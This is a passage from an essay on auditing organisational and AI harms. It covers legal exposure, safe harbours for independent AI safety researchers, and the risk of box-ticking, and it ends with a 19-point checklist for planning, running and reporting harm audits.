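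Legal exposure is a harder objection to answer, because a candid list of foreseeable harms could help someone who later sues. But the list is also evidence that the organisation took care, and leaving out a known harm carries risks too, as it did for Cruise. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit report to the board and, in some cases, regulators, and publishing a redacted version.

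Safe harbours are meant to stop the fear of punishment from discouraging people who look for or report harms. GovAI proposes them for companies that report their own incidents. Outside researchers need a different kind, which protects them from account bans and lawsuits. In 2024, more than 200 researchers asked AI companies for this protection, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell'AI* explains that companies' terms of service often prohibited the necessary tests, and that researchers had no formal way to appeal against a suspension.

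Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and want to avoid leaving a gap in liability. Even a generous safe harbour would not give researchers access to a company's internal records. They could test a public model without fear, but investigating an unreleased one would still require the developer's cooperation or a legal order.

The last objection is that organisations will fill in the forms and change nothing. A team can draw a dark logic model that contains only trivial harms, and an auditor can confirm that a company followed a weak policy. Brundage and colleagues share this worry and propose a body that would check auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. A commissioner can also ask for a check that is much harder to fake than a completed checklist, in which the reviewer chooses several events from the raw records and traces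 how each was handled up to the published report.

### Checklist

Before the programme or test starts:

1. Draw a chain from each main activity to a plausible harm, with help from people who might suffer it.
2. Choose the harms to ask about or test for directly, and add an open question or search.
3. List the harms that nobody will record, with reasons.
4. Date the plan and give a copy to someone outside the organisation.

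While it runs:

5. Look for harm equally often in every group.
6. Keep the original descriptions and logs.
7. Ask someone independent to check for worsening results.

In the report:

8. Give a result for every harm in the plan, or explain why there is none.
9. Say who looked for harms, how and when, and who judged the cause.
10. Give counts and denominators, including zeros.
11. List the people, runs, dates and systems left out.
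12. Put the main harms in the opening summary.
13. Say what nobody examined.

In the contract with outside reviewers:

14. Let them widen the scope.
15. Give them raw records and access to staff of their choice, and protect staff who talk.
16. Allow enough time, with an early date for basic facts.
17. Disclose who pays, and any other business between the parties.
18. Let the organisation correct factual errors but not veto publication.
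19. Require a statement of what the organisation withheld or removed, and whether the conclusions depend on it.
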